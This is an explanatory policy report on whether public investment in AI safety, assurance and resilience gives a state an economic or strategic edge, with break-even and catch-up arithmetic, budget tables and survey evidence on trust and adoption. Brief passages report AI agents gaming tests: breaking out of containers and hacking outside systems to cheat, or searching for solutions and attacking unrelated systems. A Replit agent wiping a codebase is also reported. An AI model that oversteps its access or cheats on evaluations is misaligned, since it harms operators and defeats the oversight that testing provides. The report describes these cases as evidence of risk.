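# Whether national investment in safer AI can give a state an economic or strategic advantage

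## What is claimed, and what would count as an advantage

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research aims to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control. AI assurance is the testing, auditing and certification that lets outsiders judge whether a system is trustworthy. Governments pay for both, mainly to protect the public. Some officials and researchers argue that this spending can also make a country richer or more powerful than its rivals.

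Jason Matheny, as president of the US research organisation RAND, argued to the science committee of the US House of Representatives on 22 June 2023 that the United States could make safety a "differentiator" for its AI industry, as it once did for aircraft, cars and medicines (Matheny 2023, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). In his account, government involvement in standards and testing makes products safer, consumers come to trust them, and the country's firms lead the market as a result. He added that a major accident could erase the American lead, much as nuclear accidents set back nuclear power.

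In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026), also at RAND, expects damaging AI incidents to become a normal part of economic life, because firms are putting unpredictable software into systems that are already complex and tightly connected. On this view, a country's net gain from AI is its benefits minus the damage from incidents. A country that was second to develop advanced AI could therefore overtake the first if it were more resilient, meaning better able to contain AI incidents and recover from them.

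At full strength, then, the claim is that a state which puts public money into safety will end up ahead of one that puts the same money into speed, and that rivals cannot cheaply copy what it has bought. There are five routes by which this might happen:

1. Fewer and cheaper accidents. Firms lose less when an AI agent (a system that acts on its own) wipes a codebase or leaks customer data.
2. Faster adoption. Hospitals, banks and ministries buy sooner when they can tell which systems work.
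3. Sales of assurance. Firms that learn to test AI at home can sell the service abroad, including conformity assessment, the checks that show a product meets a standard or law before it goes on sale.
4. Influence over rules and trade. A state with good tests has a stronger hand in writing international standards. A large market's rules may also spread because firms find it easier to follow them everywhere, which scholars call the Brussels effect.
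5. More dependable military and intelligence systems, which commanders can use in more situations because they know when the systems fail.

Jackson sorts the benefits by what countries compete over: building artificial general intelligence, adopting AI across the economy, dominating the global market for it, turning it into military power, and avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. He thinks good risk management helps in all five contests. He supports this with a sentence or two of reasoning on each, but no measurements.

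### Funding, buying and regulating

Three policies are called safety investment. A government can fund research, as when the UK's AI Security Institute offers more than £15 million in grants to outside scientists. It can buy or require assurance, such as by paying for tests of a model or refusing to sign a contract without a test report. Or it can regulate, which binds even firms that don't want its money.

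Matheny's five recommendations cover all of these. He wanted research "moonshots" and prize competitions, and more resources for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. He also wanted risk assessments before a model is trained and attacks by friendly testers before it is released. But he also asked for companies to be required to report large AI projects, such as computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, and for customer-screening clauses in federal contracts. Someone could consistently accept the prizes and reject the reporting requirement.

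The distinction matters because taxpayers pay for a grant, while a developer bears most of the cost of a rule and may pass it on through higher prices or later releases. So evidence that regulation slows firms is poor evidence against a public laboratory. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) defends only the laboratory, in the form of a testing centre that companies use by choice. The centre would be modelled on NIST's facial-recognition tests, which since 2017 have ranked algorithms that developers submit voluntarily.

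Much of what Jackson recommends is emergency planning, insurance, protection of infrastructure and help for displaced workers. He sets aside measures aimed solely at preventing incidents, though he insists that this is no argument against prevention. His argument strongly supports spending on resilience but only indirectly supports spending on safety research.

### Better off, or ahead?

Suppose a state spends $100 million on a method for catching errors in AI agents, and the method saves its firms $300 million. The state is $200 million better off than it would have been without the spending, which is an absolute gain.

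Now suppose the researchers publish the method, and a rival's firms also save $300 million without the rival paying anything. The first state is still $200 million better off, but its rival is $300 million better off. The first state's relative advantage, meaning its gain compared with its rival's, is therefore minus $100 million.

Capture is the share of a benefit that stays with the state that paid for it, in this case half of the $600 million. Spillover is the share that reaches others who did not pay, here the other half. Real spillovers are easy to find. For example, OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports on recent models list several weaknesses that the UK institute discovered, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. British taxpayers funded the discovery, but when the two American companies fix the weaknesses, their customers worldwide benefit.

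The safety tax is the speed, performance or money that someone gives up to make a system safer. A developer that holds back a finished model for two months of testing pays this tax in lost sales if a competitor releases one in the meantime.

The two kinds of success require the state to keep very different shares of the benefit. Let *B* be the whole benefit, *k* the share that the paying state keeps, and *c* its costs, including any safety tax that its own firms bear. Its absolute gain is *kB* − *c*. If a single rival receives the remaining (1 − *k*)*B* at no cost, the paying state's lead changes by (2*k* − 1)*B* − *c*. With the figures above, the programme breaks even if the state keeps a sixth of the benefit, but it improves the state's position against the rival only if the state keeps more than seven-twelfths, or about 58 per cent. Spillovers spread over many countries, most of them not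 rivals, so the real threshold for gaining on the rival will usually fall between these two figures.

### Three conditions

For safety spending to give a state an advantage, three things have to be true.

The spending must cause the benefit. If developers would have done the same work anyway, for fear of lawsuits or of losing customers, public money has merely replaced private money. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission to the White House from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives the standard reply that companies underfund work that has an uncertain commercial payoff or that they have no reason to publish, such as evaluation methods for very capable systems. Even good research may produce no national benefit if nobody has to act on it. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office inside NIST, seems to have tested an Anthropic model days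 before the government forced it offline in 2026. Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision, and reports that the administration stopped CAISI publishing its assessments in June.

The state that paid must keep enough of the benefit, and how much is enough depends on its goal. It can tolerate a great deal of spillover to other states if it only wants an absolute gain, but not if it wants to pull ahead of a particular rival.

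The spending must also bring a larger benefit than the same money would if spent on computing power, skills or adoption. Break-even analysis can show only part of this, because it works out how large a benefit must be for a given outlay to pay for itself. A testing programme could cover its costs and still return less than a data centre or a training scheme would have.

### Who believes it

Jackson compared the main strategy documents of the United States, China and the European Union. He found that planners in all three write about AI risk but do not treat skill in managing it as a source of national advantage.

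In the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, advantage comes from developing and deploying AI quickly. Jackson notes one main exception, a commitment to keep the federal government at the forefront of evaluating national-security risks in frontier models, the most capable ones. China's 15th Five-Year Plan provides for a system to manage AI risk from design through to use, and its AI+ initiative, a programme to spread AI through the whole economy, adds monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Neither document presents these measures as ways to outdo other countries. Safety is central to the EU's AI Act, but the European Commission does not use it to seek a relative advantage for the bloc or its member states. Other governments, many of them middle powers (states with wealth and influence but no leading position in AI), worry mostly about digital sovereignty and what will happen to them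 if someone else builds advanced AI first.

This finding concerns formal strategies, and even there the distinction is not clear. Jackson's own notes quote an American aim of making AI systems more robust and controllable so that the country can use them "to their fullest potential" in national-security work, which is more or less the military route.

Politicians have claimed such an advantage more openly. House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the record of the 2023 hearing, shows that the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, called building American values into AI "central to our economic competitiveness and national security" and said that progress did not have to come at the expense of safety. MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that in January 2026 the White House science adviser,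 Michael Kratsios, told the same committee that good standards from CAISI and NIST would spread the technology across many industries. The next month four senators, two from each party, introduced a bill to establish CAISI in law. One of them, Maria Cantwell, predicted in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center* that its tests and voluntary standards would keep the United States ahead in innovation and competitiveness for decades.

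The plainest official statement of the claim came from the British government, after Jackson's paper. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers wrote that managing AI risks gives investors the confidence to build in Britain, increases adoption and leads to growth. All of these people were promoting a programme or a bill, so their statements show that the claim has reached governments but are weak evidence that it is true.

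A reviewer of Jackson's paper raised a different kind of advantage, which Jackson mentions in a note but does not pursue. States can use safety concerns, and the remedies they prefer, to favour their own firms in the global market. For example, a government might campaign for an international test that its own companies already pass and foreign ones do not. Its companies would gain even if the test never prevented an accident. Jackson considers only measures that actually reduce the damage. Outsiders would find it hard to tell these from measures that only favour domestic firms, particularly where states bargain over standards. A commercial gain from such a campaign would not show that safer AI itself gives a state an advantage.

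### Who doubts it

Sceptics argue that safety slows down the country that pays for it. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports the opinion of industry insiders that the race for AI supremacy may be impossible to reconcile with safety. Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and leading developers must outpace competitors to earn that money back. President Trump, who has ruled out slowing AI down, wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" Mills also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who does not believe that companies can scale AI safely at all and wants them to stop using their vast computing power to improve models. If he is right, serious safety measures would slow AI development a great deal.

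Jackson attributes this view to picturing AI development as a sprint to a finish line, where advantage comes only from getting there first, so risk management almost by definition cannot supply it. He answers that the benefits of advanced AI will arrive over years, and that many resilience measures concern how people use AI rather than how developers build it, so they need not slow research. That seems right for a power company's fallback plan, but the argument is much weaker for the two-month test before release, which delays the very firms that are racing. Much therefore depends on whether the leader in AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage. If it does, even a small delay could do a state more harm than any accident short of catastrophe.

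### How much states spend

Public budgets for this work are small. The AI Security Institute, which tests leading models and researches safeguards, puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. Its parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), planned £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. HM Treasury announced another £120 million in October 2026.

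CAISI has far less. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* gives the centre's appropriation for fiscal 2026 as $10 million, the same as in the previous two years. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that wants a larger CAISI, adds a share of a $10 million loan, for a total of about $15 million. IFP also estimates the cost of the duties that the AI Action Plan assigns to the centre. Four streams of specialist work come to $52 million a year, of which the largest, developing evaluations and standards, accounts for $24.6 million. Support staff, overheads, contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million. A minimal version would cost $26 million.

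| Item | Amount | Period or status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute, current funding | £66 million | per financial year | AI Security Institute |
| UK AI Security Institute, planned funding | £240 million | total, 2026/27 to 2029/30 | DSIT |
| UK AI Security Institute, extra funding | £120 million | announced October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| US CAISI, current funding | about $15 million | fiscal 2026 | IFP |
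| US CAISI, White House request | $27 million | fiscal 2027 | IFP |
| US CAISI, estimated need | $84 million | per year | IFP |
| US CAISI at the UK's share of government spending | $850 million | per year, hypothetical | IFP |
| Private AI investment, US firms | $109.1 billion | 2024 | CNAS |
| Private AI investment, Chinese firms | $9.3 billion | 2024 | CNAS |

The $27 million has been requested but is not yet law. In November 2026 Congress was still negotiating science budgets, with stopgap funding due to run out on 11 December, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind the House bill on CAISI, told colleagues in July that the centre would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, though his bill provides $20 million.

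American firms' AI investment in 2024 was roughly 7,000 times CAISI's present budget. The ratio shows little beyond the difference in scale, because the private total covers all kinds of AI work, including some on safety.

Other public spending on AI is the fairer comparison, because a finance ministry could spend the money there instead. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the institute received £240 million of a £2 billion AI plan, or 12 per cent, in Britain's June 2025 settlement. The rest went to uses such as a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and a unit to back British AI. For the autumn 2026 Budget, techUK's *Budget Bytes* lists more than £415 million for "AI security" in a package of over £700 million, but about £295 million of the security money is for biosecurity and cyber defence, so the Budget was less generous to safety than the label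 suggests.

The US administration has asked Congress for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. The $84 million that IFP wants for CAISI is less than 0.2 per cent of that amount.

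## Fewer and cheaper accidents

Safety spending benefits a state most directly if it reduces the damage that AI systems do. Jackson expects regular AI incidents, based on the book *Normal Accidents*, in which the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why certain technologies will occasionally fail however careful their operators are. In a system with many interacting parts, two small faults can combine in ways no designer foresaw. If operators also cannot stop the process or isolate the failed part, the failure spreads before anyone understands it. AI agents act so fast that operators have even less time to react.

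His case for the resilient latecomer depends on benefits and incident costs both building up over many years. He borrows the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's distinction between the sprint to build advanced AI and the marathon of putting it to use.

How much resilience helps in the marathon depends on how much damage there is. Jackson describes four futures that all have large benefits from AI and differ only in the harm that comes with them.

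| Scenario | What incidents are like | Worldwide result |
|---|---|---|
| Significant net benefit | Mostly cheap and confined to one firm; large ones are rare | Benefits far exceed costs |
| Small net benefit | More frequent or larger, with lasting disruption and some unrest over lost jobs | Benefits slightly exceed costs |
| Small net cost | Frequent major disruption that spreads through industries and across borders | Costs slightly exceed benefits |
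| Significant net cost | Close to catastrophic, with countries hit repeatedly by other countries' incidents | Costs far exceed benefits |

Resilience gives a country slightly better margins in the mildest future, but Jackson expects it to determine which firms and states survive in the worst. Countries that never tried to build advanced AI would also need resilience, because other countries' accidents would affect them and they would have few benefits of their own to offset the damage.

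### How long a latecomer needs

Jackson drew graphs of the two middle scenarios to show how a runner-up could overtake the winner. In both, the runner-up gets advanced AI some time after the winner and enjoys the same benefits, but its incident costs are 5 per cent lower, and it ends up ahead. The graphs are notional and give no dates or amounts, but these can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

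Suppose AI brings each country benefits worth *b* a year. The leader loses *c* of that to incidents, so it gains *b* − *c*. The follower starts *T* years later and cuts its incident costs by a fraction *d*, so it gains *b* − (1 − *d*)*c*. After *t* years, counted from the leader's start, the leader has accumulated (*b* − *c*)*t* and the follower (*b* − (1 − *d*)*c*)(*t* − *T*). These totals are equal when

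*t* = *T* × (*b* − (1 − *d*)*c*) / (*dc*)

Let *b* be 100 and *d* be Jackson's 5 per cent. If incidents cost 90, the leader gains 10 a year and the follower 14.5, so the follower catches up after about 3.2 times the head start, counted from when the leader began. For a country two years behind, that is about six and a half years. If incidents cost 20, the leader gains 80 a year and the follower 81, so catching up takes 81 times the head start, or 162 years for the same country.

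The next table gives the catch-up time as a multiple of the head start, for different incident costs and degrees of resilience.

| Incident costs as a share of benefits | Follower cuts costs by 5% | Follower cuts costs by 20% | Follower avoids all incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 381 | 96 | 20 |
| 20% | 81 | 21 | 5 |
| 50% | 21 | 6 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |

The result depends mostly on how much incidents cost. Better resilience helps, but a country cannot save more than it would have lost. If incidents cost a fifth of AI's benefits, even a country that avoided all of them would take five times as long as its rival's head start to draw level.

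If two countries adopt AI at the same time, the more resilient one leads from the first year, provided its rival cannot get the same saving. The formula gives the longest delay that a saving can offset. Over ten years, a 5 per cent cut in incident losses makes up for a delay of about three years if incidents consume 90 per cent of benefits, but only about six weeks if they consume 20 per cent. In the latter case, a country would need more than 13 years to make up for a two-month test that delayed all its use of AI.

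Jackson's graph of the small-net-cost scenario looks better for the follower, but the follower gains only within a narrow range of incident costs. If incidents cost 102, the leader loses 2 a year while the follower gains 3.1. The follower is ahead from the start because it avoided the early losses. But a 5 per cent saving turns a loss into a gain only if costs stay below about 105. At 110, the follower loses 4.5 a year and the leader loses 10. Both would then do better to stop using AI, unless the damage came from other countries' systems, which they could not switch off.

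### What incidents have cost so far

Any advantage from fewer accidents therefore depends on how large incident costs are compared with benefits, and the evidence on this is weak. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says its chapter on responsible AI, which covers incidents, is limited by "persistent gaps in measurement".

Jackson collects examples of AI accidents from 2025 and 2026. An agent from the coding company Replit wiped a firm's codebase during a test run. At Meta, someone followed an AI agent's instruction and exposed sensitive data to other employees. AI-assisted code changes caused major outages at Amazon. Jackson doesn't estimate what any of these cost, but he judges that the costs so far have been relatively modest and have fallen largely on the people and organisations that caused them. This fits his mildest scenario, in which a latecomer has the least chance of catching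 up.

The incidents had become more alarming by September 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, lists reports of agents that broke out of their containers and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. He also mentions an AI-powered cyber capability that could affect a billion people. These reports are evidence of what could go wrong, but they don't measure the cost of actual damage.

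For possible future costs, Jackson draws on a study he wrote with David Frelinger, *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters* (2025). According to RAND, the study aimed to work out what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. Jackson and Frelinger used past cyber incidents, industrial accidents and natural disasters as analogies to describe plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Even the largest fell well short of a national catastrophe. The range is too wide to show which scenario a country should plan for, especially since the total cost also depends on how often incidents happen.

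The best benchmark for the cost of an AI accident is a software failure that did not involve AI. In July 2024, the cybersecurity firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and stopped them from restarting. Technicians had to repair the machines by hand, and the failure disrupted airlines, infrastructure and private companies. Jackson cites estimates of more than $5 billion in costs for US firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

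Suppose AI added 1 per cent to US GDP, a gain that Dave Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, puts at more than $310 billion a year. One CrowdStrike-sized incident a year would then cost American firms less than 2 per cent of that gain. It would take about 56 such outages a year, or more than one a week, to wipe out 90 per cent of it.

This comparison leaves out some costs that Jackson counts, including crime committed with AI and unrest among people who lose their jobs to it. Agents are also gaining access to more systems, so past damage may be a poor guide to future damage. Even so, his claim that a small edge in resilience can overturn a head start requires far more damage than any of his examples caused.

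### If benefits and costs change over time

Jackson holds costs constant for simplicity, and the catch-up formula likewise holds benefits constant. That assumption matters a great deal if a lead in AI compounds.

Suppose each country's yearly net gain grows at a rate *g* for as long as it uses AI, because its firms learn or because AI helps to build better AI. The leader is then always *T* years further along the same curve. The follower can overtake only if

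(1 + *g*)<sup>*T*</sup> < 1 + *dc*/(*b* − *c*)

With a two-year head start, a 5 per cent saving and incident costs of 90, the follower eventually passes the leader only if growth stays below about 20 per cent a year. With incident costs of 20, growth must stay below about 0.6 per cent a year.

Researchers at RAND disagree about how much being first is worth. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a game-theoretic study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, suggests that incentives will favour acceleration until states find a way to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks. Jackson objects that work of this kind assumes a massive and durable advantage for the first mover and ignores the costs that might threaten it. In RAND's podcast *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger and Karl Mueller also warn against treating the contest as winner-takes-all,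 mainly because states that believe in a single decisive finish line behave less predictably, though this does not show that the belief is false.

Jackson hopes that AI risks will decline as the technology matures, but that would weaken his argument, because falling incident costs leave less for a resilient country to save. Suppose annual incident costs start at 90 and halve every five years, while annual benefits stay at 100. A two-year head start is then worth about 43 to the leader. A follower that cuts its incident costs by 5 per cent saves only about 25 over all future years, so it never catches up.

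Other assumptions favour the follower. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year to develop advanced AI, and whoever wins will have investors and creditors to repay. A follower may get the technology without those obligations. It can also learn from the leader's mistakes and adopt more mature systems. Jackson counts all of these as advantages for the follower, and they may well matter more than a 5 per cent difference in incident costs. But a country with no safety budget could gain much the same advantages by waiting, so they are not returns on safety spending.

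### When the damage crosses borders

Jackson generally assumes that the benefits of AI stay near the country that adopts it, while the damage spreads to other countries. A follower may therefore suffer from the leader's accidents before it has any AI of its own. He acknowledges in a note that the follower's later gains from AI must first make up for this harm.

The debt can be large. In the example with incident costs of 90 and a two-year head start, the follower caught up after about six and a half years. If the leader's accidents also cost the follower 9 a year while it waited, it would start with a debt of 18. The follower gains only 4.5 a year on the leader, so catching up would take four years longer.

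On the other hand, cross-border damage makes resilience at home more valuable compared with prevention at the source. A power company that can detect and block misbehaving agents is protected wherever they come from, but a rival country's power company gains nothing. Preventing an accident at the developer helps everyone it would have affected. If an American programme had stopped CrowdStrike's faulty update, about three-fifths of the savings would have gone to other countries.

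A state that wants to get ahead of its rivals therefore has a reason to prefer resilience to safety research, because rivals can also use published safety results. Many of Jackson's resilience measures need little research. A firm can limit how many orders an agent places in an hour, restrict which systems the agent can reach, and keep a manual way of doing the same job. Emergency services can rehearse their response to an outage caused by an AI system.

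Other measures depend on unsolved technical problems. Firms need monitoring that detects when an agent departs from its role. Operators of a shared data centre need to identify which customer's system is causing harm, or they may have to disconnect every customer. Jackson reports that players in RAND's crisis exercises struggled to work out in time what to shut down. Public research money could help solve these problems, but its effect would be hard to separate from that of the drills and spending limits.

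Governments may also have to coordinate some of the work. Jackson points to a problem that scholars identified after the attacks of September 2001: a firm connected to poorly protected neighbours may see little point in protecting itself. If every firm reasons this way, the whole economy stays exposed.

### When a research programme pays for itself

Safety research can be worth the money even if it does not help a country overtake its rivals. RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (March 2026) used break-even analysis to examine whether a major national programme could be worth its cost under various plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This description comes from a summary on Society Speaks, a public discussion site, titled *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering*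 (2026).

Break-even analysis is suitable here because people can judge whether the benefit needed to cover the cost of research is believable, even though nobody can forecast what the research will discover.

If AI incidents would otherwise cost a country $50 billion a year for five years, a hypothetical $10 billion safety programme would break even by preventing 4 per cent of the $250 billion total. That assumes annual losses roughly ten times what the CrowdStrike outage cost US firms. With losses equal to one such outage a year, the programme would have to prevent 40 per cent of the damage. If incidents cost only $1 billion a year, it could not pay for itself within five years even by preventing all of them.

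The required cut in damage is larger if the research might fail. To break even on average, a programme with a one-in-four chance of working has to prevent 16 per cent of the $250 billion when it does work. Only damage that firms would not have prevented anyway counts towards the total.

It is hard to say whether a 4 per cent cut is realistic. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consider it uncertain how well legal and policy measures work against the worst harms. They used a Delphi study, a structured way of collecting expert judgement, with 24 American specialists. Their subject was law and policy rather than laboratory research, but a government planning a research programme faces much the same uncertainty.

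Such a programme would also be far larger than anything the US government now runs to test AI models. $10 billion would cover a thousand years of the present appropriation for CAISI, which Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The break-even calculation does not show whether a government could spend a thousand times as much equally well.

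A programme can pass this test comfortably and still do little for a country's position. Suppose again that AI adds $310 billion a year to the US economy and that incidents cost $50 billion a year. The government spends $2 billion a year on research that cuts the damage by 10 per cent, or $5 billion. The return is two and a half times the outlay, but the country's net gain from AI rises only from $260 billion a year to $263 billion. If the country had fallen one year behind an otherwise identical rival to get this saving, it would need about 88 years to catch up.

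### Spending against catastrophe

These sums leave out the possibility that AI kills everyone. The economist Charles Jones included it in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) and arrived at far larger budgets.

Jones starts from the value that US government agencies put on preventing one death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. Officials already reason this way about ordinary dangers. Platypus Economics, a newsletter that explains Jones's work, gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That comes to $1.2 million a life, well below the official value.

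In Jones's model, a typical person decides how much income to spend on reducing the risk over a period of about ten years. At the end of the period, AI either causes extinction or does not. The person is selfish and gives no weight to future generations. If *s* is the best share of income to spend, then

*s*/(1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones first tries cautious numbers: an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. Multiplying them gives 0.018, so spending about 1.8 per cent of GDP would be worthwhile.

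He then builds a fuller model, in which spending has diminishing returns and some of the risk cannot be removed. In his baseline, he assumes that the risk is 1 per cent, that half of it is removable, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, optimal spending is 15.8 per cent of GDP each year. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, optimal spending falls to 8.3 per cent.

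Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly varied inputs, since nobody knows the right ones. Gilson reports that the best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8 per cent of GDP. In about a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending did too little to reduce it. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year, or more than $310 billion for the United States, is justified in most cases.

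The result is less robust than the high value of life makes it look. With Jones's other baseline values unchanged, the best spending drops to zero if the risk is below about a quarter of 1 per cent, or if spending a full year's GDP would remove less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk. For the size of the risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. But his figure for the effectiveness of spending is an assumption, and it is the figure a safety research programme would most need to know. Since writing the paper, Jones has gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, as Platypus Economics discloses.

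Even if Jones's numbers are right, they do not show that the spending would give a country an advantage over others. Suppose the United States spends $310 billion a year and prevents an extinction that would have included China. China also survives, and pays nothing. If the two countries value survival equally, each receives half of the benefit. The benefit therefore cancels out of the formula for a country's lead, (2*k* − 1)*B* − *c*, leaving only the cost. The United States is much better off than it would have been, but its position relative to China is worse by $310 billion a year.

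Gilson quotes Jones as saying that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. States that care about their lead face the same temptation to leave safety spending to others. Jones suggests a tax on AI chips to pay for safety research, and international controls like those on nuclear weapons. Only the controls would require rivals to share the cost.

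## Trust, demand and the speed of adoption

Preventing an AI accident often protects rival countries as well. A country should find it easier to keep the gains from faster adoption, because a hospital that uses AI well raises output mainly in its own country. Supporters of public spending on AI safety expect it to speed adoption by making AI systems safer. People and firms would notice the improvement, trust the systems more and use them more, which would raise productivity.

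A strong form of this argument, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, is that the country that first establishes trusted frameworks for AI will set global standards and command higher prices. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) focuses on domestic adoption. It argues that companies and government agencies need confidence that AI is reliable and secure before they can get its full benefits, so the federal government should speed up the research that would justify that confidence.

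Both arguments assume that a lack of trust is holding adoption back. That assumption is their weakest part, because in recent years people have started using AI far more while trusting it less.

### Do people notice safer AI?

Some evidence suggests that public money can make AI safer. Britain's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses for American developers to fix, and in July 2026 it measured how often models cheat, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking unrelated systems. According to CyberScoop, the researchers found no link between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, and they suspect that training methods are the cause. If so, building more capable models will not by itself stop the cheating, but work aimed at the problem could reduce it.

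The public seems barely aware of what governments do about AI. The best evidence is *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), an online survey that the consultancy KPMG helped to fund. In it, 83 per cent of respondents did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. The sample was 48,340 people in 47 countries, surveyed between November 2024 and January 2025, with at least 1,001 in each country, matched to the adult population by age, sex and region.

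The same team had surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022. Over the next two years, Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes and the European Union passed its AI Act. Yet the average rating of whether existing laws make AI safe did not change. In Germany, which the Act covers, the share of people who thought the rules were adequate fell from 41 to 31 per cent.

Across eight kinds of assurance, such as monitoring a system's accuracy or letting a human override it, an average of 83 per cent of respondents said they would be more willing to trust a system that had them. Independent checking by a third party, which is close to what public testing programmes provide, ranked lowest at 74 per cent. Respondents did not have to pay more or wait longer for the safer system, so their answers don't show whether they would.

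Gillespie and colleagues also estimated what predicts trust, using a statistical model that weighs several influences at once. Belief that current safeguards are sufficient, combined with confidence in the organisations that build and use AI, had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.62. The coefficients for the other influences were 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge of AI and −0.08 for worry about risks.

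This supports public spending on safety less strongly than it first appears to. The model measures whether people *believe* the safeguards work, and a government might be able to raise that belief with an advertising campaign. The answers also came from the same people in one sitting, so a generally trusting person would tend to score high on everything. Finally, the model predicts whether people approve of AI, not whether they use it.

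### Does trust lead to use?

More than a billion people now use AI. In the 47-country survey, 66 per cent of respondents used it regularly, although 54 per cent were wary of trusting it.

The changes between 2022 and 2024 fit the theory even less well. The share of employees who said their organisation used AI rose from 34 to 71 per cent, and the share who used it themselves rose from 54 to 67 per cent. Yet trust in AI at work fell meaningfully in 10 of the 17 countries, including Brazil, where it dropped from 77 to 56 per cent, and Japan, where it dropped from 43 to 27 per cent. Gillespie and colleagues note that the two surveys questioned different people, so they show national trends, not changes in individuals' views. ChatGPT came out between the surveys, and access to cheap, useful tools evidently affected adoption more than doubts about them did.

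Trust could still make some difference to adoption. Employees who trusted AI more also used it more often, with a correlation of 0.46, so trust is associated with about a fifth of the variation in use. But the influence could easily run the other way, as people come to trust a tool that has helped them. A poll by the public relations firm Edelman, reported by Fortune (2025), found trust nearly 40 points higher in most markets where generative AI had helped people to understand complex ideas. Fewer than a fifth of those who resisted AI had had very negative experiences with it. People who resisted AI stayed away because they worried about their data, so better data protection might bring in some of the remaining non-users.

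Comparing countries does not support the theory either. At least 80 per cent of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Egypt regularly used AI at work. None of the six was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which governments launched in the month the survey began. Britain, which has one of the best-funded of these institutes, ranked 32nd of the 47 countries for use at work, and the United States ranked 24th.

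Membership is only a rough guide to spending, and an online survey in Nigeria or Egypt misses everyone who is offline. But people in emerging economies reported more use even after the researchers adjusted for age and education. British use might have been even lower without the institute, but a country doesn't need a large safety budget to adopt AI quickly.

An experiment could settle the question, but neither Edelman nor Gillespie's team ran one. Gillespie's team randomly assigned people to answer questions about one of four kinds of AI, such as tools for health care or hiring. This shows how attitudes differ between uses, but not what happens when a system becomes safer. A better test would randomly assign hospitals to receive either an independent safety report on an AI product or only the seller's brochure, then compare how many in each group bought it. A government that already pays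 for testing could run this trial cheaply.

The theory is most plausible for organisations that must justify their purchases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Securing Intelligence* describes American health-care organisations delaying AI in 2025 under stricter privacy standards, and banks struggling to meet rules on explaining their models and tracing where they came from. Compliance officers at these organisations may well read test reports. But the rules helped cause these delays, so the example also shows regulation slowing adoption.

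Foreign buyers also worry about losing access to a model, and tests cannot remove that worry. After the US government restricted exports of American models, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders about the danger of relying on those models. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that allies will not adopt a model, however well it performs, if Washington may cut off access without warning.

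### Does use raise productivity?

Two-thirds of employees in the 47-country survey said that AI had made work more efficient. Fewer reported an increase in revenue-generating activity (46 per cent), while 44 per cent reported no change and 10 per cent a decrease. The survey recorded employees' impressions and did not measure output.

Some employees already trust AI too much. Two-thirds of those who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56 per cent had made mistakes because of AI. A safety campaign that raises trust without making systems more reliable could cause more of these mistakes.

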